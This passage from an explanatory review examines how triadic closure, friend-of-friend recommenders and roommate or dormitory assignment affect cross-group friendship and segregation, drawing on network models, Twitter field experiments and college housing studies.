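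In their model, when closure is very common, the same preferences can lead to different stable networks, depending on where the network starts. When nine in ten meetings come through friends and s is between 0.56 and 0.70, two groups of equal size and identical preferences end up unequal. One becomes a core that mostly keeps to itself, and the other becomes a periphery whose members connect largely to the core. Chance can determine which group becomes the core. This split develops slowly, whereas the amplification of homophily takes only a few replacements per tie. Asikainen and colleagues infer that attempts to reduce segregation should come early, because a settled network is harder to change. But in their model, the starting point affects the outcome only under some combinations of closure, preference and group size. In the example with s at 0.7 and half of meetings through friends, two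 equal groups return to the same 25% after a small disturbance.

### How selective are people about friends of friends?

The best observational evidence comes from *Origins of Homophily in an Evolving Social Network* (Kossinets and Watts, 2009). Kossinets and Watts followed the email of 30,396 students, staff and faculty at a large American university for an academic year, counting two people as tied if each had written to the other within the past 60 days. They scored each pair's similarity from 0 to 6, with one point for each match on gender, age, status, field, year of study and whether the person came from the United States.

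Each extra point of similarity multiplied the odds of a new tie by 1.89 among all unconnected pairs, but by only 1.26 among pairs who already shared a contact. The most similar pairs were about 50 times as likely to connect as the least similar in the first group, but only about four times as likely in the second. Roughly 60% of new ties linked people who already shared a contact, so the weaker effect applies to most new ties.

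These results fall between the two models, because people were less selective about friends of friends than about others, but not indifferent. If belonging to the same group counts as one point of similarity, an advantage of 1.26 is well under the break-even point of 1.9, and suggestions in the example network would produce about 27% cross-group ties. Even 1.26 may overstate preference, because friends of friends who are alike may also meet more often. Among people who received many of the same group emails, a sign of shared classes or activities, similarity made almost no difference. But the data did not include race or economic status, and people may be more selective about those.

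Kossinets and Watts emphasise amplification. Similar people were also more likely to acquire a shared contact, with each point of similarity raising the odds by 55%. A modest preference can therefore shape who becomes a friend of a friend, and then who becomes a friend, over many rounds. This effect is relative to a world in which people's preferences operate without such constraints, so closure could still raise integration above its present level.

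Bachmann, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2026), in *Network inequality through preferential attachment, triadic closure, and homophily*, tested both assumptions in simulations of a growing network with a 20% minority. Closure reduced segregation when newcomers chose among friends of friends at random, as Abebe and colleagues would expect. When newcomers preferred their own group, however, more closure left segregation unchanged instead of increasing it. Bachmann and colleagues rule out people's attraction to popular contacts as the reason but do not identify the cause. In their model, unlike that of Asikainen and colleagues, newcomers always form their full number of ties and nobody drops one. A preference for one's own group among friends of friends may therefore not be enough for closure to increase segregation.

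Bachmann and colleagues then fitted their model to decades of collaborations and citations in physics and collaborations in computer science, with gender as the group. In every dataset and decade, the version in which people choose friends of friends by gender and popularity fit best. This seems to support the assumption that people stay selective, but the test was coarse. It compared only unbiased closure with closure as biased as every other choice, and left out the intermediate case that the email data suggest. The best-fitting version also differed from the unbiased one by including attraction to popular scientists, which may account for much of its better fit.

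### Experiments with follow-backs

Observational data can't fully separate whom people choose to connect with from whom they happen to meet, but an experiment can control who meets whom. In *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*, Mosleh, Martel and colleagues (2021) created eight human-looking accounts that differed only in which American party they supported and how strongly. They randomly assigned 842 Twitter users to be followed by one of these accounts and recorded who followed back. Users were nearly three times as likely to follow back an account that supported their own party as one that supported the other, a gap of about nine percentage points. Democrats and Republicans were equally selective by party.

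The accounts were strangers to the users, so neither existing friendships nor Twitter's recommender can explain the difference. But the users had all retweeted MSNBC or Fox News, two political news channels, and were more political than most people. The accounts also displayed their party in their profiles, which many real users don't. The team planned to follow 6,000 people but stopped after two days because Twitter blocked the accounts from following more.

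If people were equally selective about friends of friends, suggestions in the example network would produce 14% cross-party ties and lower its integration (last row of the table). A shared contact might weaken the preference, as it seems to in the email data, but this experiment did not test that.

*The invisible handshake* (Mosleh, Eckles and Rand, 2025) reports a later experiment on the same site, by then called X, that isolated the effect of a shared contact. The researchers' accounts first followed ordinary users, some of whom followed back. The accounts then followed people who already followed one of those users. In one condition, the connection stayed in place, so the person could see a mutual contact on the new account's profile. In the control condition, the researchers either removed the connection first, by briefly blocking and unblocking the user, or used another account that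 had never had it.

In the experiment reported in *Tendencies toward triadic closure*, a visible mutual contact made people 35% more likely to follow back. The effect was larger when the person had interacted more with the mutual contact, but much smaller than observational studies would suggest. In the university email network, for example, pairs with a shared contact were about 30 times as likely to form a tie as pairs one step further apart. Most of that difference must come from other things friends of friends share, such as interests and chances to meet.

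The 35% is an average over everyone, so it does not settle the dispute. If a mutual contact makes people 35% more willing to accept members of either party, they will still favour their own party threefold, as Asikainen and colleagues assume. If it mainly reassures people about members of the other party, the preference will shrink towards the neutral case. To find out, researchers would have to vary party and mutual contacts in the same experiment.

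### What a recommender adds

The block-model results assume that every open triad is equally likely to close, but real recommenders usually favour people with several mutual contacts. Backstrom and Leskovec's method for Facebook, for instance, could require at least four.

Suppose each group in the example network has 1,000 members. Two people in the same group share 1.7 contacts on average, and two people in different groups share 0.8. Among pairs without a tie but with at least one mutual contact, 41% are cross-group. That share falls to 28% if the platform requires at least two mutual contacts, 17% if it requires three, and 9% if it requires four. A friend-of-friend recommender could therefore raise integration above its present 20% by requiring only one or two mutual contacts, or lower it by requiring three or more, even if users had no preference. The percentages depend on group size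 and on ties being otherwise random, but a stricter requirement lowers the cross-group share in any such network with homophily.

Ranking by predicted acceptance can add to segregation. Suppose users are three times as likely to accept someone from their own group, and the platform shows friends of friends in proportion to their chance of acceptance. Only 14% of the people shown will be from the other group. Users then apply the same preference to this list, and about 5% of the resulting ties are cross-group. Their preference therefore affects the result twice, even though the platform never uses anyone's group as an input.

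A platform that wants more integration could start by relaxing the mutual-contact requirement, which widens the pool of suggestions without requiring the platform to know users' groups. Users would probably accept fewer suggestions, because mutual contacts make people more willing to connect. If users are as selective as those in the party experiment, a wider pool would not be enough, because even random suggestions would produce only 25% cross-group ties. Mosleh and colleagues conclude that algorithms may have to counteract users' preferences. Showing a mutual contact beside a cross-party suggestion would help a little. But even if the 35% increase applies equally to members of the other party, users would accept these suggestions less than half as often as suggestions of strangers from their own party.

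## Does a nudge given to newcomers last?

When a nudge produces extra cross-group ties, the gain in integration lasts only if later ties reproduce it. Abebe and colleagues study whether this happens in a model of a growing network. They say in their introduction that small changes can have an "outsized effect" on long-run segregation. Their theorems support a fairly modest version of this claim for a nudge that never stops. If the nudge stops, its effect on integration fades towards zero.

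### How the network grows

*Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends* (Jackson and Rogers, 2007) described a network in which newcomers find some contacts at random and others by searching through the contacts they already have. Abebe and colleagues use a version with groups, in which newcomers arrive one at a time. Each newcomer makes N_S first ties to people in their own group and N_D first ties to people in other groups, then makes N_F more ties to contacts of these first friends. A share α of those N_F ties come through first friends from the newcomer's own group. Nobody leaves, no tie ends, and members make no further ties once they have arrived.

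Of the N_F people a newcomer meets through friends, α is the share met through friends in the newcomer's own group. Those people can belong to either group, since a blue newcomer can meet a green person through a blue friend. For example, if the two groups are of equal size and N_S = 6, N_D = 2, N_F = 8 and α = 0.75, a blue newcomer first befriends six blue people and two green people. The newcomer then meets six more people through the blue friends and two more through the green friends.

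If integration has settled at x, a share x of the blue friends' contacts are green. A share x of the green friends' contacts are blue, so 1 − x of them are green. Of the newcomer's 16 ties, the number that cross groups is therefore

16x = 2 + 6x + 2(1 − x)

which gives x = 4/12, or 33%. For K groups, the general result (Theorem 3.1) is

long-run integration = (N_D + (1 − α)N_F) / (N_S + N_D + K/(K − 1) × (1 − α)N_F)

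In the example, 25% of first ties cross groups, compared with 42% of the ties that newcomers make through friends (closure). Abebe and colleagues prove that if first ties favour the newcomer's own group, replacing some of them with ties made through friends raises integration. In the block model, random introductions mixed the groups more than closure did. Closure compares better here because the alternative is more first ties, which are biased.

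The result assumes that newcomers accept friends of friends regardless of group, which Asikainen and colleagues reject. It also fits groups of similar size best. The formula contains no group sizes because every newcomer makes the same number of cross-group first ties, however small the other group is. If only a tenth of the population were green, two of each blue newcomer's eight first ties would go to green people. Integration would still be 33%, although random mixing would produce only 18%.

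### A nudge that never stops

If the platform permanently changes every newcomer's first ties from six same-group and two cross-group to five and three, long-run integration rises from 33% to 42%. Switching one tie in 16 directly adds about six percentage points, and another two come from later newcomers who find cross-group contacts through people who joined under the nudge.

The gain comes slowly because the old ties remain. Integration reaches only 37% by the time the network has doubled in size, and 40% by the time it has grown to ten times its original size.

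In the model, a network's starting point has no lasting effect on integration. Abebe and colleagues ran simulations from two extremes, one in which the groups had no contact and one in which everyone knew everyone, and integration settled at the same level. A permanent nudge works because it changes the rules for every later arrival, but a temporary nudge changes only the network's history, so its effect on integration doesn't last.

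### A nudge that stops

Theorem 3.4 covers a nudge that lasts for a short time compared with the age of the network. If the network has age T when the nudge ends and age t at some much later date, then

share of the effect remaining = (t/T)^(N_F/N × (Kα − 1)/(K − 1) − 1)

where N is the total number of ties each newcomer makes. In the example, the exponent is 0.5 × 0.5 − 1 = −0.75. About 59% of the effect remains when the network has doubled in age, and 18% remains at ten times its age. Without closure, the exponent would be −1 and the figures would be 50% and 10%. Closure slows the fading but never prevents it.

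The exponent measures how much of the gain later newcomers reproduce. Suppose integration is one percentage point above its usual level. A blue newcomer meets more green people through blue friends but fewer through green friends, because they now know more blue people. Three quarters of the introductions come through blue friends, so the cross-group share of introductions rises by 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points. Introductions produce half of all new ties, so the newcomer's ties are only a quarter of a point more integrated than usual, and each arrival dilutes the original gain.

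The model measures age in arrivals, so "twice the age" means twice as many members. A network that grows by 10% a year takes about seven years to double and 24 years to grow tenfold. On a very fast-growing site, most of the effect could be gone within a few years.

If the next 1,000 newcomers to a network of 10,000 people each switch one of their first ties to the other group, integration rises by about 0.6 percentage points. When the network has doubled from 11,000 to 22,000 people, the extra cross-group ties have grown from about 1,000 to about 1,200, but total ties have doubled, so the gain is down to 0.3 points. At 110,000 people, there are about 1,800 extra cross-group ties and the gain is 0.1 points.

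Abebe and colleagues point out that the number of extra cross-group ties grows more slowly than the network. But their printed formula for the long-run effect is missing a division by T, so it implies that nudging a single newcomer could raise the integration of a network of any size by six percentage points. The error inflates the effect but doesn't change how fast it fades.

### When is the effect outsized?

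The same quantity determines how much closure amplifies a permanent nudge and how slowly a temporary one fades. It is largest when people make most of their ties through contacts, mainly friends from their own group. The table shows both effects for two groups.

| Share of ties made through contacts | Share of those found through own-group friends (α) | Long-run gain from a permanent nudge, as a multiple of its direct gain | Temporary nudge: effect left at twice the age | Effect left at ten times the age |
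|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1.0 | 50% | 10% |
| Half | 75% | 1.3 | 59% | 18% |
| Half | 95% | 1.8 | 68% | 28% |
| 80% | 75% | 1.7 | 66% | 25% |
| 80% | 95% | 3.6 | 82% | 52% |

"Outsized" is a fair description of the last row, where a permanent nudge eventually has more than three times its direct effect. But this network is also the slowest to respond, with only 18% of the eventual gain reached by the time it has doubled in size. In the other rows, the amplification is smaller, and producing it means changing every newcomer's introductions for as long as the network grows, which is not a small intervention.

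After a temporary nudge ends, the number of extra cross-group ties it produces keeps growing, even as their share of the network shrinks. If each such tie can bring someone a job lead or useful advice, the nudge may keep benefiting people after its effect on integration has become too small to detect.

The model may also understate the initial effect, because it keeps α at 0.75 even for nudged newcomers. A blue newcomer with three green friends instead of two would probably meet more people through green friends. If α changed with the mix of first friends, each switched tie in the example would immediately add about a third of another cross-group tie. The temporary nudge would start that much stronger but fade at the same rate, because newcomers who arrived after it ended would have the old mix of first friends.

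### Why earlier nudges matter more

A nudged newcomer affects later arrivals only by becoming one of their first friends, and someone who joins earlier has more time to do so. Abebe and colleagues prove that in a short campaign, the earliest nudges contribute most to integration at the campaign's end. The difference is small, though. If 1,000 newcomers receive the nudge in a network of 10,000, the first nudge contributes only about 2.5% more than the last.

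The age of the network matters more than the order within a campaign. Suppose 100 newcomers each switch one tie to a cross-group one when the network has 1,000 members. By the time it has 100,000 members, those 100 extra cross-group ties have grown to about 320. If the same nudge comes when the network has 10,000 members, they grow to only about 180. A member of a small network is more likely to be among the next newcomer's first friends, so early ties have more influence on later ones.

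Universities and platforms may not want to change introductions abruptly, so Abebe and colleagues also look for the best schedule when integration can rise by only a limited amount with each arrival. The best schedule is greedy, meaning the designer switches as many ties as the limit allows for each newcomer. Delaying a switch has no benefit, because a later nudge has less time to spread.

To raise integration in the network of 10,000 by one percentage point over 1,000 arrivals, the designer would start by switching an average of 1.6 of each newcomer's eight first ties. The average would have to rise to about 1.9 by the last arrival, because the network has grown and the earlier gains have begun to fade. This is a sizeable change to newcomers' introductions for a gain of one point. The schedule maximises integration at the end of the campaign, after which the gain fades like any other.

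History seems to matter more when the outcome is who becomes popular. *Improving the visibility of minorities through network growth interventions* (Neuhäuser, Karimi and colleagues, 2022) simulated networks in which newcomers prefer members who already have many ties. The first 2,500 people joined under one set of rules and the next 2,500 under another. The effect of the same rule change on the minority's share of the 100 best-connected people depended on how strongly the first 2,500 had favoured their own group. Early arrivals tend to keep their places at the top, so a minority that starts out badly connected has trouble catching up.

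Even so, a drastic change in newcomers' preferences could overcome a bad start. When newcomers switched from strongly favouring their own group to strongly favouring the other, a minority of 10% went from less than its share of the top 100 places to more than its share. This switch is a far larger change than a nudge. Neuhäuser and colleagues also stop once the network has doubled in size, and at that point much of the original structure would remain in Abebe and colleagues' model too.

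### Old members and new members

Bramoullé and colleagues explain why individual members become better integrated as they age, even if the network as a whole does not. As the network grows, a newcomer becomes less likely to meet any given member at random. But a member who has gained many contacts is easier to find through one of them, so older members gain most of their ties with newcomers through introductions.

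Introductions through friends mix groups more than biased first meetings do. A green member who already has some blue contacts is easier for blue newcomers to find, and each blue newcomer who connects with that member gives later blue newcomers another route to them. If newcomers choose among their friends' contacts without regard to group, the mix of groups among a long-standing member's contacts gradually comes to match the population.

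The worked example meets this condition, because 75% of a newcomer's first friends are from their own group and newcomers find 75% of their later ties through those friends. The process is slow. Under Bramoullé and colleagues' formula for two groups, the first people to make ties to a blue member are 75% blue on average. The share falls to 71% among the first 16 and 62% among the first 160, still well above the population's 50%. A member receives 160 ties only when the network is about 120 times as large as when they joined.

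Two thirds of a typical newcomer's ties still go to their own group, so the network's integration stays at 33% even as its oldest members approach an even mix. A platform that judged its progress by its best-connected users would overestimate how well its groups mix. A nudge to newcomers targets their bias toward their own group, which time alone does not remove.

If people also favour their own group when choosing whom to meet through friends, the contacts of long-standing members generally never match the population's mix of groups. They may still move steadily towards it, but Bramoullé and colleagues prove this only under an extra condition on the biases.

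### Testing the model on citations

Both teams tested their models on scientific citations, which fit the models' assumptions unusually well. Papers appear in order and never leave the network, and their citations to older papers are permanent. Authors know some of their cited papers directly and find others in the reference lists of papers they have read.

Bramoullé and colleagues used about 1.5 million citations among physics papers published between 1985 and 2003 and treated subfields as the groups. They counted a citation as found through search if the citing paper also cited a third paper that cited the same source. By this rule, authors found 56% of their citations through search. The rule doesn't establish how authors found a paper, since a famous paper will appear in many reference lists whether or not anyone found it there.

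As a paper accumulated citations, a smaller share of them came from its own subfield, as the model predicts. The decline was small, about 2.5 percentage points between the first citation and the hundredth. The share rose in two of the ten subfields, general physics and the physics of gases and plasmas, and showed no clear change in a third, geophysics and astronomy. Only widely cited papers reach a hundredth citation, and they may have appealed to other subfields from the start, so some of the decline could reflect which papers become widely cited rather than a change in who cites a paper as it ages.

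Abebe and colleagues tested the formula for long-run integration on more than 1.5 million papers, mostly in computing and related fields, published between 2015 and 2020. They divided the fields into six clusters and estimated N_S, N_D, N_F and α for each. Because nobody can observe which citations authors found through other papers, the researchers gave equal weight to every possible split of a paper's citations between the two phases.

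In five clusters, integration moved towards the level the formula predicted. The exception was artificial intelligence, the largest cluster, with three times as many internal citations as the next. The researchers estimated the parameters from the same citations they were trying to explain, so the match shows that the model can describe these networks, but it doesn't show whether the model can forecast them. The test also doesn't check how a network responds to a nudge, because nobody nudged the authors in these networks.

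Abebe and colleagues set N_F to zero in the formula and estimate that closure accounts for only 3–5% of the integration in these networks, so it seems to do little to mix fields in practice. In the worked example, closure accounts for a quarter of the integration, because removing it would lower integration from 33% to 25%.

A nudge could still fade slowly even if closure contributes little to integration. If α in the example were 95% instead of 75%, closure would raise integration only from 25% to 27%, but more of a temporary nudge's effect would remain. Estimating how long a nudge would last requires N_F and α, which can't be calculated from the 3–5% figure.

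### How much do friendships resemble citations?

Friendships may depend much less on search through existing contacts. Kellogg Insight's *Meeting Strangers and Friends of Friends* (2008), an article about Jackson and Rogers' research, reports how their original model fitted six real networks. Links between web pages and citations of a famous study relied heavily on this kind of search. An almost entirely random process fitted friendships among prison inmates and romances among high-school students. If friendships on a platform formed like those in the prison, closure would hardly slow the fading of a nudge's effect, about half of which would be gone when the network doubled.

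Economists who write papers together fall between the prison and the web pages, with 4.7 random meetings for every one through a contact, compared with 0.57 for web pages. If α were 75% in both networks, then by the time each network had doubled, 53% of a temporary nudge's effect would remain among the economists and 62% among the web pages. Online friendships could be closer to the web pages than to the prison. Most new friendships on Facebook in Iceland joined people with a friend in common, although that friend may not have introduced them.

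Several of the model's other assumptions also fail for friendships. People leave platforms, drop old friends and keep making new ones long after they join. Bramoullé and colleagues acknowledge that one-way search is a poor assumption for business partnerships and job contacts, where either person can find the other. It fits citations, because older papers can't cite a new one, but a newcomer to Facebook can receive friend requests as well as send them.

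These differences could make a nudge's effect fade faster or more slowly. If people replace their ties, the effect can disappear even when nobody new joins, as it does in Asikainen and colleagues' model when a network returns to its earlier level of integration. But a newcomer who keeps meeting people through a cross-group friend could gain more cross-group ties for years, whereas a paper's reference list is fixed at publication.

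## Did assigning roommates and dormitories produce lasting friendships across groups?

Random housing assignment is the cleanest real-world test of an initial nudge. Students randomly given a roommate from another group are otherwise much like students who aren't, so later differences in their friendships should come from the pairing. Housing assignment also happens when students are forming ties fastest. In *The dynamics of U.S. college network formation on Facebook*, Overgoor, State and Adamic (2020) studied 1,181 American colleges from 2008 to 2019 and found that students added friends in a burst when they first arrived, and that those ties strongly shaped the later network. Most researchers studying housing assignment have asked whether white students with Black roommates or dorm-mates went on to have more Black friends.

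### Sharing a building

Rice University in Texas assigns each new student to one of nine dormitories, and almost all students keep that affiliation until they graduate. The university tries to spread students evenly by major, gender, ethnicity, athletic status and transfer status. It can't balance all five at once, so the Black share of each dormitory's intake varies partly by chance.

Baker, Mayer and Puller (2011), in *Do more diverse environments increase the diversity of subsequent interaction?*, used this variation and the January 2005 Facebook friend lists of 1,332 students. Research assistants judged each student's race from a profile picture and could not classify 23% of the students. The analysis covers students who were neither Black nor Asian, most of whom were white or Hispanic.

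When the Black share of a student's intake rose from 5% to 10%, the Black share of the student's friends within the dormitory rose by 1.9 percentage points. The average student had 26 friends there, so the rise equals about half a friend. The same increase in the Asian share raised the Asian share of friends within the dormitory by 2.9 points.

Students also had an average of 19 friends in other dormitories, and the mix of these friends did not change significantly. The estimate for Black friends was slightly negative. Judging by its p-value, a positive effect larger than about a third of a point is unlikely, so the lack of a significant spillover is not simply due to a small sample.

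Baker and colleagues had expected that a spillover could arise if white students met their Black dorm-mates' friends or became more interested in having Black friends generally. Neither seems to have happened on a noticeable scale. Baker and colleagues limit this conclusion to the short run, but their data covered students in every year of study, including some who had belonged to their dormitory for more than three years.

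Email records from Dartmouth College show a similar pattern. *How Do Friendships Form?* (Marmaros and Sacerdote, 2006) found that a Black student and a white student interacted three times as often if they had lived in the same first-year dormitory. But having a roommate of another race made no detectable difference to how much students emailed people of that race in general, according to the summary in *Testing Intergroup Contact Theory Through a Natural Experiment* (Albuja, Gaither and colleagues, 2024).

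### Sharing a room

Berea College in Kentucky uses a random number generator to pair first-year students as roommates, without asking about their habits or preferences, although about 30% of students request someone they met at a summer orientation. Camargo, Stinebrickner and Stinebrickner (2010), in *Interracial Friendships in College*, followed the students who entered in 2000 and 2001 and repeatedly asked them to name their four best friends. Among white students with randomly assigned roommates, 60 had a Black roommate and 321 had a white one.

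By the middle of the first year, white students had named 35.0% of their Black roommates and 36.7% of their white roommates among their four best friends. Black students had named 34.4% of their white roommates. There is no sign in the data that race affected whether roommates became friends, though there were so few mixed pairs that a true gap of ten percentage points would be hard to rule out.

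Race mattered much more when students chose from everyone they met. At the end of orientation, 66.8% of the friends that Black students named were Black, compared with 9.7% of those that white students named. Nearly all of these friendships were only days or weeks old, and the college had mixed new students more or less at random. Camargo and colleagues suggest that students may have underestimated how well they would get on with people of another race. If so, some of the tendency to choose friends of the same race would disappear once students knew one another better.

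The table shows the Black share of the friends that white students named.

| | Black roommate | White roommate |
|---|---|---|
| First year, counting the roommate | 16.5% | 6.0% |
| First year, leaving out the roommate | 8.1% | 6.7% |
| Second year, leaving out the first-year roommate | 15.9% | 5.4% |

Roommates accounted for most of the 10.5-point gap in the first year. A year later, the gap among students' other friends was also 10.5 points, so the original cross-group ties had led to roughly as many new ones. The third-year results were similar. On a list of four friends, the gap equals about 0.4 of a friend.

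Only about a third of the friends students named in the second year had been on their list the year before, which left plenty of room for new friends. Camargo and colleagues cannot tell whether white students met their roommates' Black friends or became more open to Black friends in general. Their result contradicts a 2006 study by Boisjoly and colleagues, who tentatively concluded that roommates had little or no effect on socialising across racial lines. That study included only 35 white students with Black roommates and relied on general survey questions instead of asking students to name their friends.

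Duke University made random roommate assignment compulsory for students entering in 2018. Albuja and colleagues surveyed 356 of them at the end of their first year. White students with a roommate of another race said that 48.1% of their friends were of other races, compared with 36.5% for white students with a white roommate. The corresponding figures for minority students were 61.2% and 51.3%.

These gaps resemble Berea's but may be weaker evidence of wider friendships, because students could count their roommate as a friend. For a student thinking of ten friends, the roommate alone would add ten percentage points. The Duke result could therefore be comparable to the first row of the Berea table and reflect no friendships beyond the roommate. Albuja and colleagues also say they have no causal evidence that random assignment made students' friendships more diverse. They measured friendships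 only once, and 76 of the 432 students who began the survey never gave their roommate's race.

Students who entered a year earlier could choose a roommate or ask Duke to assign one at random. Among the 226 who had an assigned roommate, those living with someone of another race did not report significantly more friends from other groups. Albuja and colleagues suggest that students who volunteer for random assignment may already be more open to such friendships. But the difference between the two years' results is small enough that it could be due to chance.

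### Choosing the next roommate

New students at the US Air Force Academy live, eat and train in squadrons that each contain about 30 first-years, and they may not enter another squadron's dormitory until the end of March. After the first year, the academy moves each student at random to a new squadron and observes whom they choose as roommates.

Carrell, Hoekstra and West, in *The Impact of College Diversity on Behavior Toward Minorities*, followed 2,602 white men through this process. They excluded anyone whose new squadron included a Black student from his old one, so any Black roommate a man chose was unlikely to be someone he already knew well. Of the men studied, 6.7% had a Black roommate in their new squadron.

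The number of Black first-years in a man's old squadron had no clear overall effect on whether he chose a Black roommate. Among men from states with relatively few Black residents, each additional Black squadron-mate raised the chance of choosing a Black roommate by about two percentage points, or 30%. But this result is of borderline statistical significance, and it disappears when Carrell and colleagues use the Black share of the squadron instead of the number.

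Carrell and colleagues found a stronger effect for Black squadron-mates' high-school records. A one-standard-deviation increase in the average record raised the chance of having a Black roommate by 1.6 percentage points. Each additional Black squadron-mate from the top third by school record raised it by about two points, while one from the bottom third made no detectable difference. They think school records stand in for traits such as perseverance, because grades predicted from all of the students' entry data had no significant effect.

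Roommates at Berea were also less likely to become friends if their school grades had been further apart. *Formation of homophily in academic performance* (2016) reports that university students' tendency to be friends with people who had similar grades almost doubled over three and a half years, mainly because students changed friends. A nudge that pairs students from different groups may therefore work less well if the students also differ academically.

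Carrell and colleagues attribute the Air Force result mainly to changed attitudes. In a survey that only 26% of students answered, white men with more Black squadron-mates were less likely to name a Black friend from outside the squadron, so a wider circle of Black friends probably does not explain their later choices.

*Examining the Impact of College Roommate Race and Ethnicity* (2026) covers a longer period and concerns students who entered a large university in the northeastern United States between 2012 and 2016. Students whom the university had placed with a roommate of another race or ethnicity were more than twice as likely to live in a mixed room in their second year as students who had chosen a roommate of their own background. Many of the students who chose would probably have done so again whatever happened in their first year, so the assignment may have caused only part of the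 gap.

The study found only limited evidence that these students lived in more mixed neighbourhoods after graduation. The same selection problem should have exaggerated any effect on neighbourhoods, so it does not explain the weak result. But rents and jobs also restrict where graduates live, and a neighbourhood's make-up is weak evidence of who a person's friends are, so the study does not establish whether the friendships lasted.

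### How close and for how long?

*Engineering Social Networks* (Einsiedler, Harmon and colleagues, 2026) compared close and loose contact among the same new students at the Technical University of Denmark. The researchers helped the university randomly assign its 2013 intake to classrooms of about 30 and, separately, to social groups of about seven. The social groups met throughout the first semester with an older student as mentor and went on a weekend trip together. The researchers gave participating students smartphones that recorded their calls, texts and physical meetings.

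Two students counted as linked if their combined contact was in the top 10% for their study programme. In the second semester, sharing a social group raised the chance of a link by 32 percentage points, from a baseline of 9%. Sharing a classroom raised it by only three points, and this effect disappeared under a stricter definition of a shared classroom.

The groups created links almost entirely by drawing three or more students together. Einsiedler and colleagues separated links between two people alone from those that formed as part of a triangle, in which three people are all linked to each other. Sharing a group made triangles much more likely but had no clear effect on separate pairs. Seven students in a group can form many triangles among themselves, while two roommates need a third person from outside the room.

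The next table shows how much more weekly contact two students had because they shared a social group. Italics mark estimates that are not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Extra contact per week | Semester 1 | Semester 2 | Semester 3 | Semester 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings off campus | 1.8 | 2.9 | *0.2* | *−0.2* |
| Text messages | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.5 | *0.1* |
| Seconds on the phone | 13 | 17 | 9 | 8 |

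The effect on meetings outlasted the groups by a semester and then disappeared. Phone calls continued at a lower level. On Facebook, about 90% of pairs from the same group were friends by the end of the study, compared with 21% of other pairs. People rarely remove old Facebook friends, so someone with only the Facebook data would have thought the effect had lasted in full.

In Denmark the ties themselves weakened, whereas in Abebe and colleagues' model a nudge fades only because newcomers dilute its effect. Einsiedler and colleagues estimated the effect on ties in general, not on cross-group ties. Cross-group ties may weaken faster, as they did at the California Institute of Technology. For *The Dynamics of Networks and Homophily*, Jackson, Nei and colleagues (2023) asked students there each autumn to name their closest friends. Between the second and third years, 29% of friendships between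 students who differed in both gender and ethnicity survived, compared with about 40% of those between students who shared a gender, an ethnicity or both.

The Danish results help explain why Rice and Berea differ. Students at Rice shared a dorm with many people and could ignore most of them, much like the Danish classmates, whereas roommates at Berea had to get to know each other.

The two studies also measured friendship differently. Facebook lists at Rice included acquaintances, and the researchers looked for new friends only in other dormitories. A roommate's friend from down the hall would count as a new friend at Berea, but as part of the dormitory effect at Rice. White students at Rice may have met some of their Black friends in the dormitory through other Black dorm-mates, but the data cannot show whether they did.

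The effects of assignment sometimes fade with time, but they can also appear late. At Berea, the effect on other friendships appeared only in the second year, when students no longer had to live with their original roommates. At the Air Force Academy, the effect appeared when students had to choose roommates from among people who were mostly new to them. At Rice, students kept the same dormitory and had less need to make new friends. Contact with another group may therefore influence later friendships mainly when people have to find new ones, though none of these studies tested this directly.

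### Why the whole campus changes so little

White students with Black roommates at Berea made more Black friends, but Camargo and colleagues found no decline in racial sorting across the college between orientation and the third year.

Part of the reason is that few white students could have a Black roommate. Black students made up 15.8% of the college, so in two-person rooms at most 19 of every 100 white students could have one, and random pairing already gives about 16 of them one. If the Black share of friends rises by 10.5 percentage points for each of those 16, the average across all white students rises by only 1.7 points. Deliberately pairing students could raise that average only slightly more.

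At Caltech, homophily was similarly stable among the students who entered in 2013. Jackson and colleagues' surveys had response rates of about 90%, far higher than most such surveys. If students had picked friends at random, about 55% of friendships would have been between people of the same gender and 32% between people of the same ethnicity.

| Share of friendships | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
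| Same gender | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| Same ethnicity | 53% | 47% | 47% |

Individual friendships changed far more than these totals. Of the friends students named in their first year, 12% were still on their lists a year later, and 36% of second-year friends remained in the third year. Part of this turnover comes from the limit of five names, since a friend who drops to sixth place disappears from the list. New friends were about as similar to the students as the friends they replaced.

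Caltech students were much more likely to befriend people in their own residential house, but 74% of friendships were between people of the same gender, both within and outside houses. Jackson and colleagues conclude that homophily is ingrained by the time people reach college and that engineering students' connections is difficult. Their data are a weak test of a nudge because houses were not assigned at random, and both students and existing residents had a say in who lived where. Sorting at Berea was just as stable, but random roommates there did change some students' friendships.

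### Assignment across 76 colleges

The largest study in this area found almost no benefit from assigning roommates. Fosnacht and colleagues (2020), in *The Relationship of First-Year Residence Hall Roommate Assignment Policy with Interactional Diversity*, asked 14,401 first-year students at 76 American institutions how often they had discussions with people who differed from them in race, economic status, religion or politics. Students with assigned roommates had barely more of these discussions than students who chose their own, and the difference was not statistically significant. White students showed no benefit either.

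This is compatible with the results from Berea and Duke, because Fosnacht and colleagues compared students by how they got their roommates, whereas the Berea and Duke studies compared them by their roommates' race. An assigned roommate is often of the same race anyway. Among 248 Duke students in a further study by Albuja and colleagues, 58% of those with assigned roommates lived with someone of another race, compared with 36% of those who had chosen theirs. If each roommate of another race raised the share of friends from other groups by 11 points, as in Duke's compulsory year, assignment would raise the average share by only about 2.4 points. The gain would probably be smaller for white students at most of the 76 institutions, since *Pick and Choose* (Gonyea, Fosnacht and Graham, 2020) reports that 86% of respondents attended predominantly white ones.

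Assignment was also associated with less favourable views of campus among some students of colour. The National Survey of Student Engagement (NSSE, 2020), which supplied the data, reports that Black and multiracial students who had chosen their roommates found their campus more supportive than those who had been assigned them. Asian and Black students who had chosen also rated their interactions with people on campus more highly. Gonyea and colleagues recommend letting students choose, and suggest that a room shared with someone of the same background can be a refuge from slights elsewhere. This is one reason to be cautious about steering such students apart.

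The survey does not show that assignment caused these differences. About a quarter of Black, Asian and Latino students chose their roommates, compared with two fifths of white students. Those who did may have arrived with a friend from home, which could make any campus feel more welcoming. Some colleges also matched roommates by questionnaire instead of at random, and the researchers did not compare students by the race of their roommate. Albuja and colleagues made that comparison at Duke, among students with compulsory random assignment. Neither white nor minority students reported a worse relationship with a roommate of another race.

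### From a shared room to a suggestion

People can ignore a platform's suggestion much more easily than they can ignore a roommate. At Berea, about 35% of the Black roommates became one of a white student's four best friends. In the Twitter experiment with partisan accounts, only about one user in twenty followed back an account that supported the other party, and a follow is a much weaker tie than a close friendship.

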